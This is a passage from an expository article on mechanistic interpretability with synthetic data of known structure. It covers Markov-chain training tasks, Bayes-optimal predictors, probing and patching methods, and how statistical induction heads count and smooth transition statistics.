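# Mechanistic interpretability with synthetic data of known statistical structure

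## What does it mean for the structure of training data to be known?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, including what each internal part does and how the parts work together. Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer learns by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) over a very large body of text. Some researchers use artificial sequences instead of text. They write a short program that generates tokens at random under fixed rules, train a small transformer on the output, and then examine the network. Because they wrote the rules, they know every statistical regularity in the data except those that arise by chance in a finite sample.

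Nobody can write such a list for natural text. Suppose someone reports that one part of a language model handles syntax because it links each verb to its subject. That part might instead link the verb to the nearest noun, or to the first noun in the sentence. In most English sentences these are the same word, so most sentences can't be used to tell the three possibilities apart.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models. Of the 147 studies that tried to read grammatical information off a network's internal activity, 85% succeeded. But 81% of the total used purely observational methods, and the review concludes that insight into the mechanisms remains limited. Similarly, *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) points out that every score for a proposed circuit, a group of parts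 that together produce a behaviour, is a proxy because the true circuit is never known.

### A process small enough to write down

A *data-generating process* is the probabilistic procedure that produces the training data. Here is a complete one, with two tokens, A and B. After an A, the next token is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After a B, the next token is A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. (Mathematicians call this a Markov chain, because the next token depends only on the current one.)

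A *data factor* is any one specifiable property of the process. The 0.9 is a data factor, and so are the dependence on only the current token and the long-run share of A, which is 80%. The researcher doesn't set that share directly. It follows from the other factors, so changing the 0.9 changes it too. This coupling makes it harder to change one factor in an experiment while holding another fixed. For example, to remove the dependence on the current token while keeping A at 80%, the researcher has to write a second process that draws each token independently and picks A with probability 0.8.

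The main attraction of synthetic data is this kind of precise control. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) cautions that many synthetic set-ups are flat sequences like this one and lack the nested structure that is central to language.

### The parts of a transformer

A *component* is a part of the network to which a researcher attributes some behaviour. Components are usually parts of the architecture, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description of these parts.

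An embedding turns each token into a vector. That vector is the initial value of the *residual stream*, a running total at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The stream does no processing of its own, but later layers can read what earlier layers added to it.

Attention heads move information between positions. For position *i*, a head assigns a weight A_ij to each position *j* up to and including *i*. It then adds the sum over *j* of A_ij · W·x_j to the stream at *i*, where x_j is the stream at position *j* and W is a matrix belonging to that head. The weights determine where the information comes from, and W determines what the head copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate. The heads in one layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up.

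Feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers) work at one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function to it, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

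If that were everything, one could read off each component's direct contribution to a logit by simple addition. Normalisation spoils this. Before a layer takes its input, most transformers rescale the stream as

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the stream's entries and γ and β are learned. Since σ depends on the whole stream, every component slightly alters the effect of every other. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the damage in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. A common shortcut treats σ as a constant when estimating what each attention head contributes to the correct logit. Its estimates were off by about 49% of the true effect on average. The group then trained the normalisation out of the GPT-2 models, at a cost of about 0.03 in prediction loss for the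 largest, and in the altered GPT-2 Small the error fell to zero. Many experiments on synthetic data use networks small enough to leave normalisation out from the start.

Whether heads, neurons and layers are sensible units is an open question. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that they are not natural units, because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things and whole layers are too coarse. Much recent work therefore replaces neurons with directions found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few learned directions. The case against neurons has since weakened, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description as the autoencoders do.

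### Knowing the process, the features or the circuit

"Ground truth" has at least three meanings in this literature, and the differences matter for what an experiment can establish.

In the A/B example, the known process gives an exact standard for the network's behaviour but doesn't determine its internals. Elhage and colleagues discuss the simplest case, a transformer with no layers, which embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it. Its logits come from the product UE, where E is the embedding matrix and U is the unembedding matrix. To predict the A/B process perfectly, the network must put the logit of A above that of B by ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 after an A, and below it by about 0.4 after a B. These two differences don't determine E or U, because multiplying E by any invertible matrix and U by its inverse leaves the product unchanged. Infinitely many networks with different weights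 therefore perform the task equally well. If the network also has an attention head and some neurons, different computations can produce the same two differences. Knowing the process still helps researchers form good hypotheses about the internals, which they then have to test.

A researcher who wants to know the exact features can construct the activations directly. They pick, say, 1,000 directions in a space of 100 dimensions and make each vector by adding up a few of them chosen at random. These vectors stand in for a network's activations, and the researcher can score any method for recovering features against the list of directions. Because no network computed the vectors, this tests whether a method recovers features but not how a network uses them.

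Researchers can also know a network's circuit because they built it in. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One is to compile a simple program directly into a transformer's weights, and the other is to train an ordinary network under a constraint that forces it to adopt a prescribed causal structure. Researchers can then check a claim that a particular head performs a particular step against the structure they built in. Knowing the circuit doesn't establish whether ordinary training would ever produce a similar network.

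Only the features and the circuit are facts about the inside of the model. Some set-ups fall between these cases. Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer transformer on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward layer of their main model has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active can fire at any position. Each layer's output is then a sum of eight vectors that anyone can look up. This identifies the units but not what they mean, which the group had to measure in the usual way. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict when the neuron would fire. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, against 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same prediction loss.

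### Probes, ablation and patching

A *probe* is a simple function, usually linear, that a researcher fits to read a known variable from activations. Before researchers can probe natural text, someone has to label it, which takes work and can lead to disagreement about what the labels mean. Synthetic data doesn't need manual labeling, since the program that generates it can record its hidden variables next to every token.

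The main weakness of probes remains even with perfect labels. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. In the A/B network, a probe could read the current token from the residual stream before any training, because the embedding put it there. The same thing happens at scale. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a language model with random weights. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested the link between presence and use directly. They fitted probes for sentence structure to 32 models and compared probe accuracy with the models' accuracy on a benchmark, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. Across the whole benchmark, probe accuracy did not significantly predict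 grammatical accuracy. On some difficult items, they also checked whether the probe had found the grammatical link being tested, such as the one between subject and verb. The probe's success at finding that link matched the model's success on the item only 40–60% of the time.

*Ablation* removes a component's output and measures what changes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes overwriting the output with zeros, with its average over the dataset, or with its value on some other input. Zeros and averages may be values that the component never produces in normal operation. If so, a drop in performance may only show that later layers received inputs they don't normally get. Ablation can also understate a component's importance. If a second pathway carries the same information, or later components compensate, performance may barely change even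 though the model normally relies on the ablated component.

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three forward passes (runs of the network from input to output). The model outputs "Paris" on the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Rome" on the target prompt "The Colosseum is in". The third pass runs the Colosseum prompt again, but with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to carry the difference.

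A component can be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it. Suppose two heads each carry the city and either one alone is enough. Copying either head's activation from the Paris run into the Rome run will produce "Paris", but copying one head's Rome activation into the Paris run changes nothing, because the other head still supplies the answer. If the network needs both heads together, single patches into the Rome run do nothing, and single patches into the Paris run break the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes these as OR and AND cases. One should therefore patch in both directions. Patching one component at a time also only finds candidates. To confirm a whole circuit, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends patching many components at once and checking that the behaviour follows.

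A patch also cannot show how the model processes what the two prompts share. Both prompts call for a city, so the experiment cannot locate the parts of the model that determine that the answer is a city. A known process helps because the researcher can generate pairs of sequences that differ in one chosen variable, and then other pairs that differ in another.

Published claims are often stronger than these tools can support. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. This was a pilot, and the result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. In a typical case, a paper uses patching to show that a set of components is sufficient, then calls that set "the circuit",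 as though no other set would be.

### Three questions about causes

So far, "cause" has meant a component's effect on the network's output. The word has two other uses in experiments on synthetic data, and they are easy to confuse.

In the A/B process, each token sets the odds for the next. The researcher knows this from having written the program, but the data would not reveal it, because the sequence has exactly the same statistics read backwards. For example, the pair AB occurs with frequency 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and BA with frequency 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Even a network that learned the process perfectly would have no information about the direction of causation.

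Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, call this *behind-data causality*, meaning causal processes outside the model, in so far as the model represents and uses information about them. They distinguish it from *within-model causality*, the mechanisms that operate inside the network as it runs, which ablation and patching investigate. They argue that simple Markov experiments entangle the two. If each token depends on the token a fixed distance back, then a head that attends to the token at that distance matches the process by design. Its attention pattern appears to show the true causal structure, but a head that merely attended to wherever the useful information was would produce the same pattern. Their experiment shuffles tokens that share a common cause, so that a token's position no longer reveals its causal role.

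Neither of these covers what in the data caused the *weights*. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes data attribution, which concerns the influence of training examples, from component attribution, which concerns the parts of the trained network. If ablating a head ruins a trained network's predictions, that shows what the head does now, but not whether a particular data factor made it form or whether it would have formed anyway, given the architecture and the random starting weights. To find out, one has to change the data and train again, for instance on a process with the same token frequencies but without the dependence in question.

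Even then, how one changes the data matters. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) describes a chain in which the process produces a corpus, the corpus produces a trained model, and the researcher measures the model against the process. A researcher might have many A/B processes with different probabilities and want to know what frequent BB pairs do to a network. If the researcher selects corpora that contain many BB pairs, this also selects for processes that produce them often, so any difference between the trained networks might come from some other property of those processes. The researcher can instead intervene by changing how the corpora are sampled, so that they contain many BB pairs while the mix of underlying processes stays the same.

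## What should a network compute when the process behind its data is known?

In the A/B process, the probabilities never change, so a network can store them in its weights. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder task, which draws new transition probabilities at random for every training sequence and generates the tokens from them. The network therefore has to estimate the probabilities from the tokens so far, with its weights fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

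Take a chain on two symbols, a and b. The program picks the probability of moving from a to b uniformly between 0 and 1, picks the probability of moving from b to a in the same way, and tosses a fair coin for the first token. Suppose the result is

a b a a b a b b a

What probability should a network give to b as the next token?

### The Bayes-optimal predictor

Nine tokens are too few to determine the chain's true probabilities. The *Bayes-optimal predictor* averages the predictions of every chain that could have produced the sequence, weighting each by how probable that chain makes these tokens. It is the best possible next-token predictor for someone who knows the process but not its hidden values.

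The current token is a, so only the probability *p* of moving from a to b matters. In the sequence, b followed an a three times and a followed an a once. A chain with a given *p* makes those four moves with probability p³(1 − p). The moves out of b carry no information about *p*, because the program drew the two probabilities independently. The weighted average of *p* is therefore

∫ p⁴(1 − p) dp / ∫ p³(1 − p) dp = (1/30) / (1/20) = 2/3,

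with both integrals running from 0 to 1. So b should get 0.667.

Adding one imaginary observation of each move to the real ones gives the same answer: (3 + 1)/(4 + 2). This works more generally when the prior, the distribution from which the program draws the probabilities, is a Dirichlet distribution. That is a standard family with one parameter α for each possible next token, and setting every α to 1 makes it uniform. The optimal probability of a token is then

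(count + α) / (total + sum of the αs),

where "count" is how often that token followed earlier occurrences of the current one, and "total" is the number of all such moves.

The prior is also a data factor, and changing it changes the target. With both αs at 0.1, most chains are lopsided, and the target after the same nine tokens is 0.738. With both at 10, most chains are close to even, and the target is 0.542. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tested whether transformers learn the prior behind their training data. One network was trained on flips of coins whose bias was always 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias from 0 to 1. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the corresponding Bayes-optimal predictors.

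The exact answer also depends on small details of the process, such as how the first token is chosen. Edelman and colleagues draw it from the chain's long-run distribution instead of tossing a coin. An initial a is then weak evidence that the chain spends much of its time on a, so the exact answer for the example drops from 0.667 to 0.640. They note that the difference becomes negligible as the context grows.

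The optimal prediction cannot always be written as a simple formula. In one example, *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior in which the next-token probabilities for long contexts resemble those for shorter ones. The optimum is still an average over possible chains, but it has no simple closed form, so the paper compares its networks with good counting methods instead. These methods are not optimal, so a network can beat them. Researchers do much of this work because it can give exact answers. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) points out that without an exact answer, nobody can measure how far a network is from the optimum. Its "wind tunnel" is a controlled task whose exact posterior (the updated distribution over the hidden values) the researcher can compute at every step. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*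 (2025), which uses the same term, adds that "Bayesian" here describes the network's predictions and implies no probability distribution over its weights.

### What an optimal predictor has to keep track of

The calculation needed only the current token and the two counts of what had followed a. This summary of the sequence is a *sufficient statistic* for the next token, meaning that once it is known, the rest of the sequence adds nothing to the prediction. A summary is not sufficient if two sequences share it but have different correct predictions, a test given in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026). A network that kept only such a summary would give both sequences the same output, so it would get at least one of them wrong.

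Single-token counts fail this test. The sequence

a a a b b b b a a

also contains five a's and four b's and also ends in a. But here b followed an a only once in four moves, so the optimal probability of b is (1 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.333. Any network that is optimal on both sequences must distinguish them somehow.

A trained network may well keep more information than it needs to predict optimally. The correct prediction is the same after the coin flips heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, so an ideal predictor could be in the same internal state after both. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) found that trained recurrent networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal predictors, but suggested that they might represent such sequences with different states. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) likewise reports that the memory states of trained predictors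 often don't correspond to the smallest summary sufficient for prediction. A network may therefore still be optimal even if a probe finds the order of the flips in its activations.

Whether a summary is sufficient also depends on how far ahead it must predict. The moves out of a are enough to predict the next token, but the token after that also depends on the moves out of b. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) found both kinds of summary in transformers that had reached the Bayes-optimal loss on random walks over a grid. A linear probe could read a summary sufficient for the walk's whole future just after the attention layer. The summary for the next step alone was not cleanly readable there, but it was after the final normalisation.

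### Measuring what a network has not learned

The usual measure of the distance between two predictions is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a reference distribution P and a model's distribution Q over the next token *j*, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(j) · log₂(P(j)/Q(j)),

where the sum runs over all tokens and the unit is the bit. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If Q gives zero probability to a token that P allows, it is infinite.

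KL divergence fits the problem because of how networks train. The training loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Feder and Urbanke write the expected loss of any predictor Q as

loss of Q = loss of the optimum + average D(optimum‖Q).

The first term is the lowest achievable loss. The second is the loss due to what the network has yet to learn, and it is zero only if the network's predictions are optimal. The researcher can calculate it by subtracting the first term from the total loss, without looking up the hidden probabilities behind each sequence.

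In the example, the optimal predictor gives b a probability of 0.667 and has an expected loss of 0.918 bits on the next token. A uniform guess of 0.500 has an expected loss of 1.000 bits, a gap of 0.082 bits from the optimum. Add-one counts of single tokens give b a probability of (4 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 5/11 = 0.455, with a gap of 0.132 bits. Counting tokens is worse than guessing uniformly on this sequence, although it is better on average. Over long sequences from such chains, the average loss per token is 1 bit for the uniform guess, about 0.81 bits for single-token counts and about 0.69 bits for transition counts.

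A network's gap to the optimum differs from its distance to the chain's real probabilities. If the real probability of moving from a to b were 0.8, the optimum's prediction of 0.667 would have a loss 0.063 bits higher than a prediction made with knowledge of the chain. Feder and Urbanke call the average of this extra loss *regret*. Even a network that matches the optimum has some regret, especially early in a sequence. Edelman and colleagues plot their test loss as the divergence from the real chain, so a network whose curve levels off above zero may already match the optimum.

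### A ladder of predictors

A network that falls short of the optimum may still be computing something sensible. To find out what, researchers compare its outputs with those of several simpler predictors, each limited to a particular statistic, and see which is closest. Edelman and colleagues did this with the three predictors above at successive points in training and found that the closest match changed.

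In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained networks on a fixed set of between 8 and 1,024 chains, so a network could also memorise the chains and use the context only to work out which one it was seeing. Suppose the training set contained just two chains, which switch symbol with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The example sequence has six switches and two repeats, which makes the first chain 256 times as likely as the second. The optimal predicted probability that the next symbol is b is then 0.798.

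| Predictor | a b a a b a b b a | a a a b b b b a a |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Single-token counts, add-one | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Transition counts, add-one | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Choice between two memorised chains | 0.798 | 0.202 |

*Probability that each predictor gives to b as the next token.*

The second sequence has the same single-token counts as the first but reverses the transitions. If a network's output is the same for both sequences, the network isn't using transitions. A change from about 0.67 on the first to about 0.33 on the second suggests that it uses transition counts.

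Many inputs are much less useful for telling predictors apart. On long sequences from a memorised chain, a predictor that counts transitions and one that recognises the chain give nearly the same answer. In the ten-symbol chains of Gibson and colleagues, the two converged after about 10,000 tokens. They therefore used 256-token sequences, half from training chains and half from new ones, and measured the KL divergence from each of four predictors to the network. A network that has memorised the training chains predicts badly on new ones. The networks' outputs were almost always close to those of one of the four predictors. But when the training set was large, some networks resembled two of the single-token predictors at once, because both of those were close to a uniform guess.

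Feder and Urbanke found that a token's first appearance makes a good test. In one of their processes, the transition probabilities out of all 64 tokens are variations on one base distribution, so transitions out of other tokens help predict what follows a new one. Predicting from token frequencies works fairly well when the variations are small. With the largest variations, a frequency-based predictor was 0.211 bits worse than the optimum after 64 tokens, while the transformer was 0.012 bits worse.

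Comparing predictions is safer than comparing average losses, because two predictors can have the same average loss and make their errors on different inputs. The average loss determines the predictions only when it is optimal. In another of their processes, each of 16 labels stands for a pair of symbols that evolve independently, and the network has to discover the pairing in each sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the optimal predictor has a regret of 0.038 bits, and a predictor that ignores the pairing has 0.124. Two-layer transformers had 0.143 and 0.134, and eight-layer ones with more training had 0.040. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the two-layer networks missed the pairing.

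### Locating the failure

An average can also hide a network's poor predictions in a rare context, since its overall gap may look small if it does well in common ones. But the KL divergence is a sum over contexts, so one can regroup its terms. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states the chain rule for doing this: the divergence between two distributions over pairs is the divergence for the first element plus the average divergence for the second given the first. Applying the rule repeatedly gives one term for each prediction in a sequence.

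*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* groups these terms by the parts of a known automaton. This is a machine with finitely many states, in which each state has its own probabilities for the next symbol. In the deterministic automata used there, the symbols so far determine the current state. The total divergence is then

D = Σ w(q) · D_q,

where w(q) is how often the process visits state *q*, and D_q is the network's average divergence at histories that lead to *q*.

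The A/B process is an automaton whose state is the last token. Suppose a network ignores that token and always assigns A a probability of 0.8, its long-run share. Its gap averages 0.153 bits per token, with 0.053 bits after an A and 0.551 after a B. Positions after a B are a fifth of the total but contribute 72% of the gap, so they are the first place to look for what the network is missing.

Splitting further, by transition or by symbol, gives terms that are harder to interpret because some can be negative. After an A, the network gives B a probability of 0.2 when the right value is 0.1. This overestimate contributes −0.08 bits, and the underestimate of A more than offsets it. Only the split by state guarantees that no term is negative. In the automaton experiments, a split by state showed that a transformer had difficulty in the states that track whether the number of b's so far is odd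 or even.

### What the optimum leaves open

The loss weights every context by how often it occurs in training, so it constrains behaviour on rare contexts only weakly and on impossible ones not at all. For example, a network trained on just the two chains that switch with probability 0.8 or 0.2 could make predictions by recognising the chain or by counting transitions. Both methods give nearly the right answer on long training sequences, so their training losses barely differ. But on a sequence that strictly alternates between a and b, recognising the chain never gives a switch a probability above 0.8, while counting transitions gives one that approaches 1.

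Trained networks sometimes match the Bayes-optimal predictor even on data unlike anything in training. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on tokens that stood for pairs of independent symbols under a fixed code, then tested them with the code scrambled. A Bayes-optimal predictor that still assumes the old code never recovers, however long the sequence. In one version of the test, its regret after 1,024 tokens was 2.299 bits, and the transformer's was 2.309. This match is an empirical finding about these networks, and Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss doesn't establish that a network computes a posterior.

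The optimal predictions also don't determine how a network computes them, as the A/B example showed. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proves results about what a predictor can achieve with a sufficient summary, but notes that they don't imply that every layer of a trained transformer holds one. Gibson and colleagues obtained nearly the same predictions from two different circuits. Their transformers usually counted transitions with a statistical induction head, an attention circuit that looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The researchers then made this circuit impossible by forcing the second attention layer to attend equally to all positions. Networks trained on enough different chains still came close to the optimal predictor when the residual stream had about as many dimensions as there were transition probabilities to store. In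 these networks, the feed-forward layers did much of the computation.

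## How do attention heads estimate the statistics of a Markov chain?

To predict what follows a b a a b a b b a, a network has to find the earlier a's and count which tokens came right after them. This is hard for a single layer of attention. A head at the last position can find the earlier a's by comparing the current token with every earlier one, but it needs the tokens that follow them, and nothing at those positions records that the previous token was an a. Edelman and colleagues found that two-layer networks learned to use transition counts in their experiments, while one-layer networks never did. They also proved that two layers with one head each are enough to compute the transition frequencies.

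### The two-layer circuit

An attention head computes a *query* vector and a *key* vector from the residual stream at each position. The score between position *i* and an earlier position *j* is the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key. In many designs, the distance between the two positions also affects the score. Softmax turns the scores for position *i* into attention weights that add up to 1.

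The head in the first layer is a *copying head*. Its scores depend only on relative position, with the previous position scoring *c* and every other position scoring 0. At position *i*, the previous token gets a weight of e^c/(e^c + i − 1). With *c* = 5, that is 95% at position 9 but only 43% at position 200, so long sequences need a large *c*. The head writes the previous token into a part of the residual stream that the position's own token doesn't occupy, so each position then holds both tokens.

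The second-layer head is a *matching head*. Its query at the last position is the current token, and its key at each position is the stored predecessor. The score is β if they match and 0 otherwise.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | a | a | b | a | b | b | a |
| Stored predecessor | – | a | b | a | a | b | a | b | b |
| Same as the current token? | – | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

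*What the matching head compares when the current token is the a at position 9.*

If β is very large, the head divides its weight equally among positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. It copies the tokens at those positions, not their predecessors. Three of the four are b's, so b gets a probability of 3/4.

An ordinary induction head copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Edelman and colleagues call their version a *statistical induction head* because it averages over the tokens that followed all the earlier occurrences.

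The average is a probability, but the network has to output logits, which are on a logarithmic scale, so it also needs to convert one to the other. Edelman and colleagues' construction approximates the logarithm with a straight line. With two symbols, a line whose slope gives the correct output for a probability of 0.75 turns 0.90 into about 0.85. They report that the approximation can still come close to the Bayes-optimal loss. In a full transformer, the feed-forward layers could do this conversion. Feder and Urbanke suggest testing a design in which attention selects and accumulates the relevant tokens and the feed-forward layers learn to turn the totals into a forecast.

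### How the circuit forms

Edelman and colleagues mostly used chains with two or three symbols and trained two-layer attention networks without feed-forward layers. The loss fell quickly, stayed almost flat for a long time, and then fell quickly again. At first the predictions were close to uniform. During the plateau they were closest to predictions based on single-token counts, and after the second drop they matched predictions based on transition counts.

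The attention patterns also changed during training. At first, attention was spread evenly over all positions, which is enough to estimate how often each token occurs, since an even average of the tokens gives their frequencies. By the end, each position in the first layer attended to the one before it. In the second layer, when the current token was a 2, the head attended to the tokens that had followed earlier 2s. The researchers warn that the second layer's pattern depends on the first layer's output, so it can look quite different from the final pattern even when the second layer's own weights are close to their final values.

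The plateau is long because each head is of little use without the other. The matching head needs stored predecessors to compare, and storing them lowers the loss only if a later head reads them. Edelman and colleagues studied this in a simplified model, where one set of weights over distances stands in for the copying head and one matrix for comparing tokens stands in for the matching head. The first training step pushes the matrix towards matching identical tokens, but it also pushes the distance weights towards the current position, which leads to single-token counts. The previous position becomes dominant only from the second step.

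Gibson and colleagues found a similar dependence in a reduced model with ten symbols. Its training depends mainly on δ, the strength of attention to the previous token, and β, the strength of matching. In a rough calculation, the loss near the plateau depends only on the product of δ and β, so when both are zero, changing just one of them doesn't change the loss. A more careful calculation shows two weak effects that increase both numbers. For example, averaged over random chains, the next token is slightly more likely than chance to repeat the one before the current token, so attending one step back immediately lowers the loss a little. Both effects get weaker as sequences get longer. Once δ and β are large enough, the softmax amplifies them and the loss drops sharply.

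Edelman and colleagues also tested whether learning to use single-token counts first helps networks reach the better solution. They varied the training chains from ones where single-token counts are Bayes-optimal to ones where they are no better than a uniform guess. (With two symbols, the second case arises when a chain moves from a to b with the same probability as from b to a, so both symbols are equally common in the long run.) Networks trained on chains where single-token counts were useless learned much faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. This suggests that the easy solution delays the better one. Changing the chains also changes which transition probabilities occur, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause. But the simplified model supports this reading, because the strong initial push towards the current position disappears on chains where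 single-token counts are useless.

Attention patterns show where information could flow but not whether the network uses it. Gibson and colleagues therefore ablated the connections between components in their two-layer transformers one at a time, replacing what each carried with its average. The connections that mattered were those of a statistical induction head, except that most of the matching head's input passes through the first feed-forward layer, which the circuit doesn't strictly need. The circuit formed only when the training set had more than about 94 different chains. With fewer, the networks memorised the chains.

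### From counting to smoothing

Exact counting estimates probabilities poorly from few observations. After a b a, the only earlier a led to b, so hard matching gives b a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite if a comes next. The optimal probability is 2/3. Averaging also discards the sample size. Three b's out of four and 300 out of 400 both give 3/4, although the optimal prediction is 0.667 in the first case and 0.749 in the second.

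D'Angelo and colleagues showed that the same circuit can do better if β is finite. Their result covers chains of any order *k*, meaning that the next token depends on the last *k* tokens. Let *T* be the current position and *V* the number of symbols. Each position *s* that has a full context of *k* tokens before it gets the weight

w_s = exp( Σ β_r · [x_(s−r) = x_(T+1−r)] ),

where the sum runs over *r* from 1 to *k* and the bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if not. The weight therefore grows exponentially with the overlap between the context before *s* and the current context. The probability of symbol *m* is

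P(m) = ( e^κ/V + Σ_(s: x_s = m) w_s ) / ( e^κ + Σ_s w_s ).

The terms in e^κ come from a beginning-of-sequence token, a fixed marker that many language models place before the text. In this construction, the marker's content is an equal mixture of all the symbols, and it receives the score κ whatever the current token is.

Take the nine-token example again, with *k* = 1 and no marker. Suppose a match has a weight of 9 (β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2) and a mismatch has a weight of 1. The four matching positions hold three b's and the four mismatching ones hold one, so b gets

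(9·3 + 1) / (9·4 + 4) = 28/40 = 0.70.

That estimate is closer to the optimum of 0.667 than hard matching's 0.75, which reduces the KL divergence from 0.025 bits to 0.004. Changing β alone can move the circuit between transition counts and single-token counts. At β = 0 every position counts equally, so the estimate is the share of b's at positions 2 to 9, which is 0.50.

The marker works differently. Let matching be hard again, and give the marker the weight of two matches. Its content is half a and half b, so it adds one imaginary observation of each:

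(3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.667,

which is the optimal answer. The marker also gives the circuit a way to take the sample size into account. With four matches it receives a third of the attention, and with 400 matches it receives about 0.5%.

Partial matching can only approximate this. A match weight of 5 also gives exactly 2/3 on the nine-token sequence, but after b a b a the right weight is 2. D'Angelo and colleagues give a formula that adjusts β to the sequence length and gets close to the optimum on average.

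Statisticians worked on this problem long before neural networks, because language models based on word counts constantly have to make predictions from contexts that are rare or absent in their training text. The marker reproduces *additive smoothing*, which adds a constant to every count. Partial matching resembles *Jelinek–Mercer smoothing*, which mixes the estimates from contexts of different lengths in fixed proportions. In the example, 0.70 is a mixture of 80% transition counts and 20% single-token counts: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50. But the circuit's proportions depend on how many positions match. If only one of the eight positions had matched instead of four, transition counts would have made up 50% of the mixture. If none had matched, the prediction would have used only single-token counts, much like *Katz back-off*, which uses the longest context that has occurred before.

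The circuit also uses matches that classical methods ignore. If the example is an order-2 chain, its current context is the pair b a. Suppose each matching token multiplies a position's weight by 9. Positions 4 and 7 follow the same pair, so they each get a weight of 81. Position 5 follows a a, which matches only the more recent token, and position 9 follows b b, which matches only the older one, so they each get 9. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing gives position 9 no special weight, because it counts only matches in an unbroken run ending at the most recent token.

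### What the prior does to the matching head

D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on order-2 chains with five symbols under two priors. Under the *independent* prior, the program draws a separate next-token distribution for each of the 25 possible pairs, so what follows one pair says nothing about another. Additive smoothing is then optimal. Under the *hierarchical* prior, the distribution after a pair varies around a distribution that belongs to the pair's more recent token, which in turn varies around a common base. What followed other pairs with the same recent token is then useful evidence about a rare pair. ("Hierarchical" describes how the program draws the probabilities. The sequences themselves have no nested structure.)

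Under the independent prior, networks with a marker attended to exact matches and to the marker, as additive smoothing requires, while networks without one spread their attention over partial matches. Both kinds of network came close to the optimum. Under the hierarchical prior, the networks spread their attention over partial matches even when they had a marker, and they beat every version of additive smoothing that the researchers tried. The researchers also built the circuit by hand and trained only its two matching weights, β₁ for the more recent token and β₂ for the older one. This circuit did as well as the fully trained networks.

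The trained networks also learned a larger β₁ than β₂. This fits the hierarchical prior, under which two pairs with the same recent token have related distributions, while pairs that share only the older token generally don't. The group calls this an interpretation, not a proof that the ordering is optimal.

These results link a data factor quite precisely to a component, because the circuit is the same under both priors and only the way the matching head divides its attention changes. The priors also differ in how lopsided the distributions tend to be, so the relation between contexts may not be the only cause. The evidence for the mechanism comes from attention patterns and learned weights, without ablation. Much of it comes from *disentangled* transformers, which store each layer's output in its own section of the residual stream instead of adding it to the rest, making the weights much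 easier to read. The same attention patterns also appear in a standard transformer with feed-forward layers and normalisation.

### Chains that look further back

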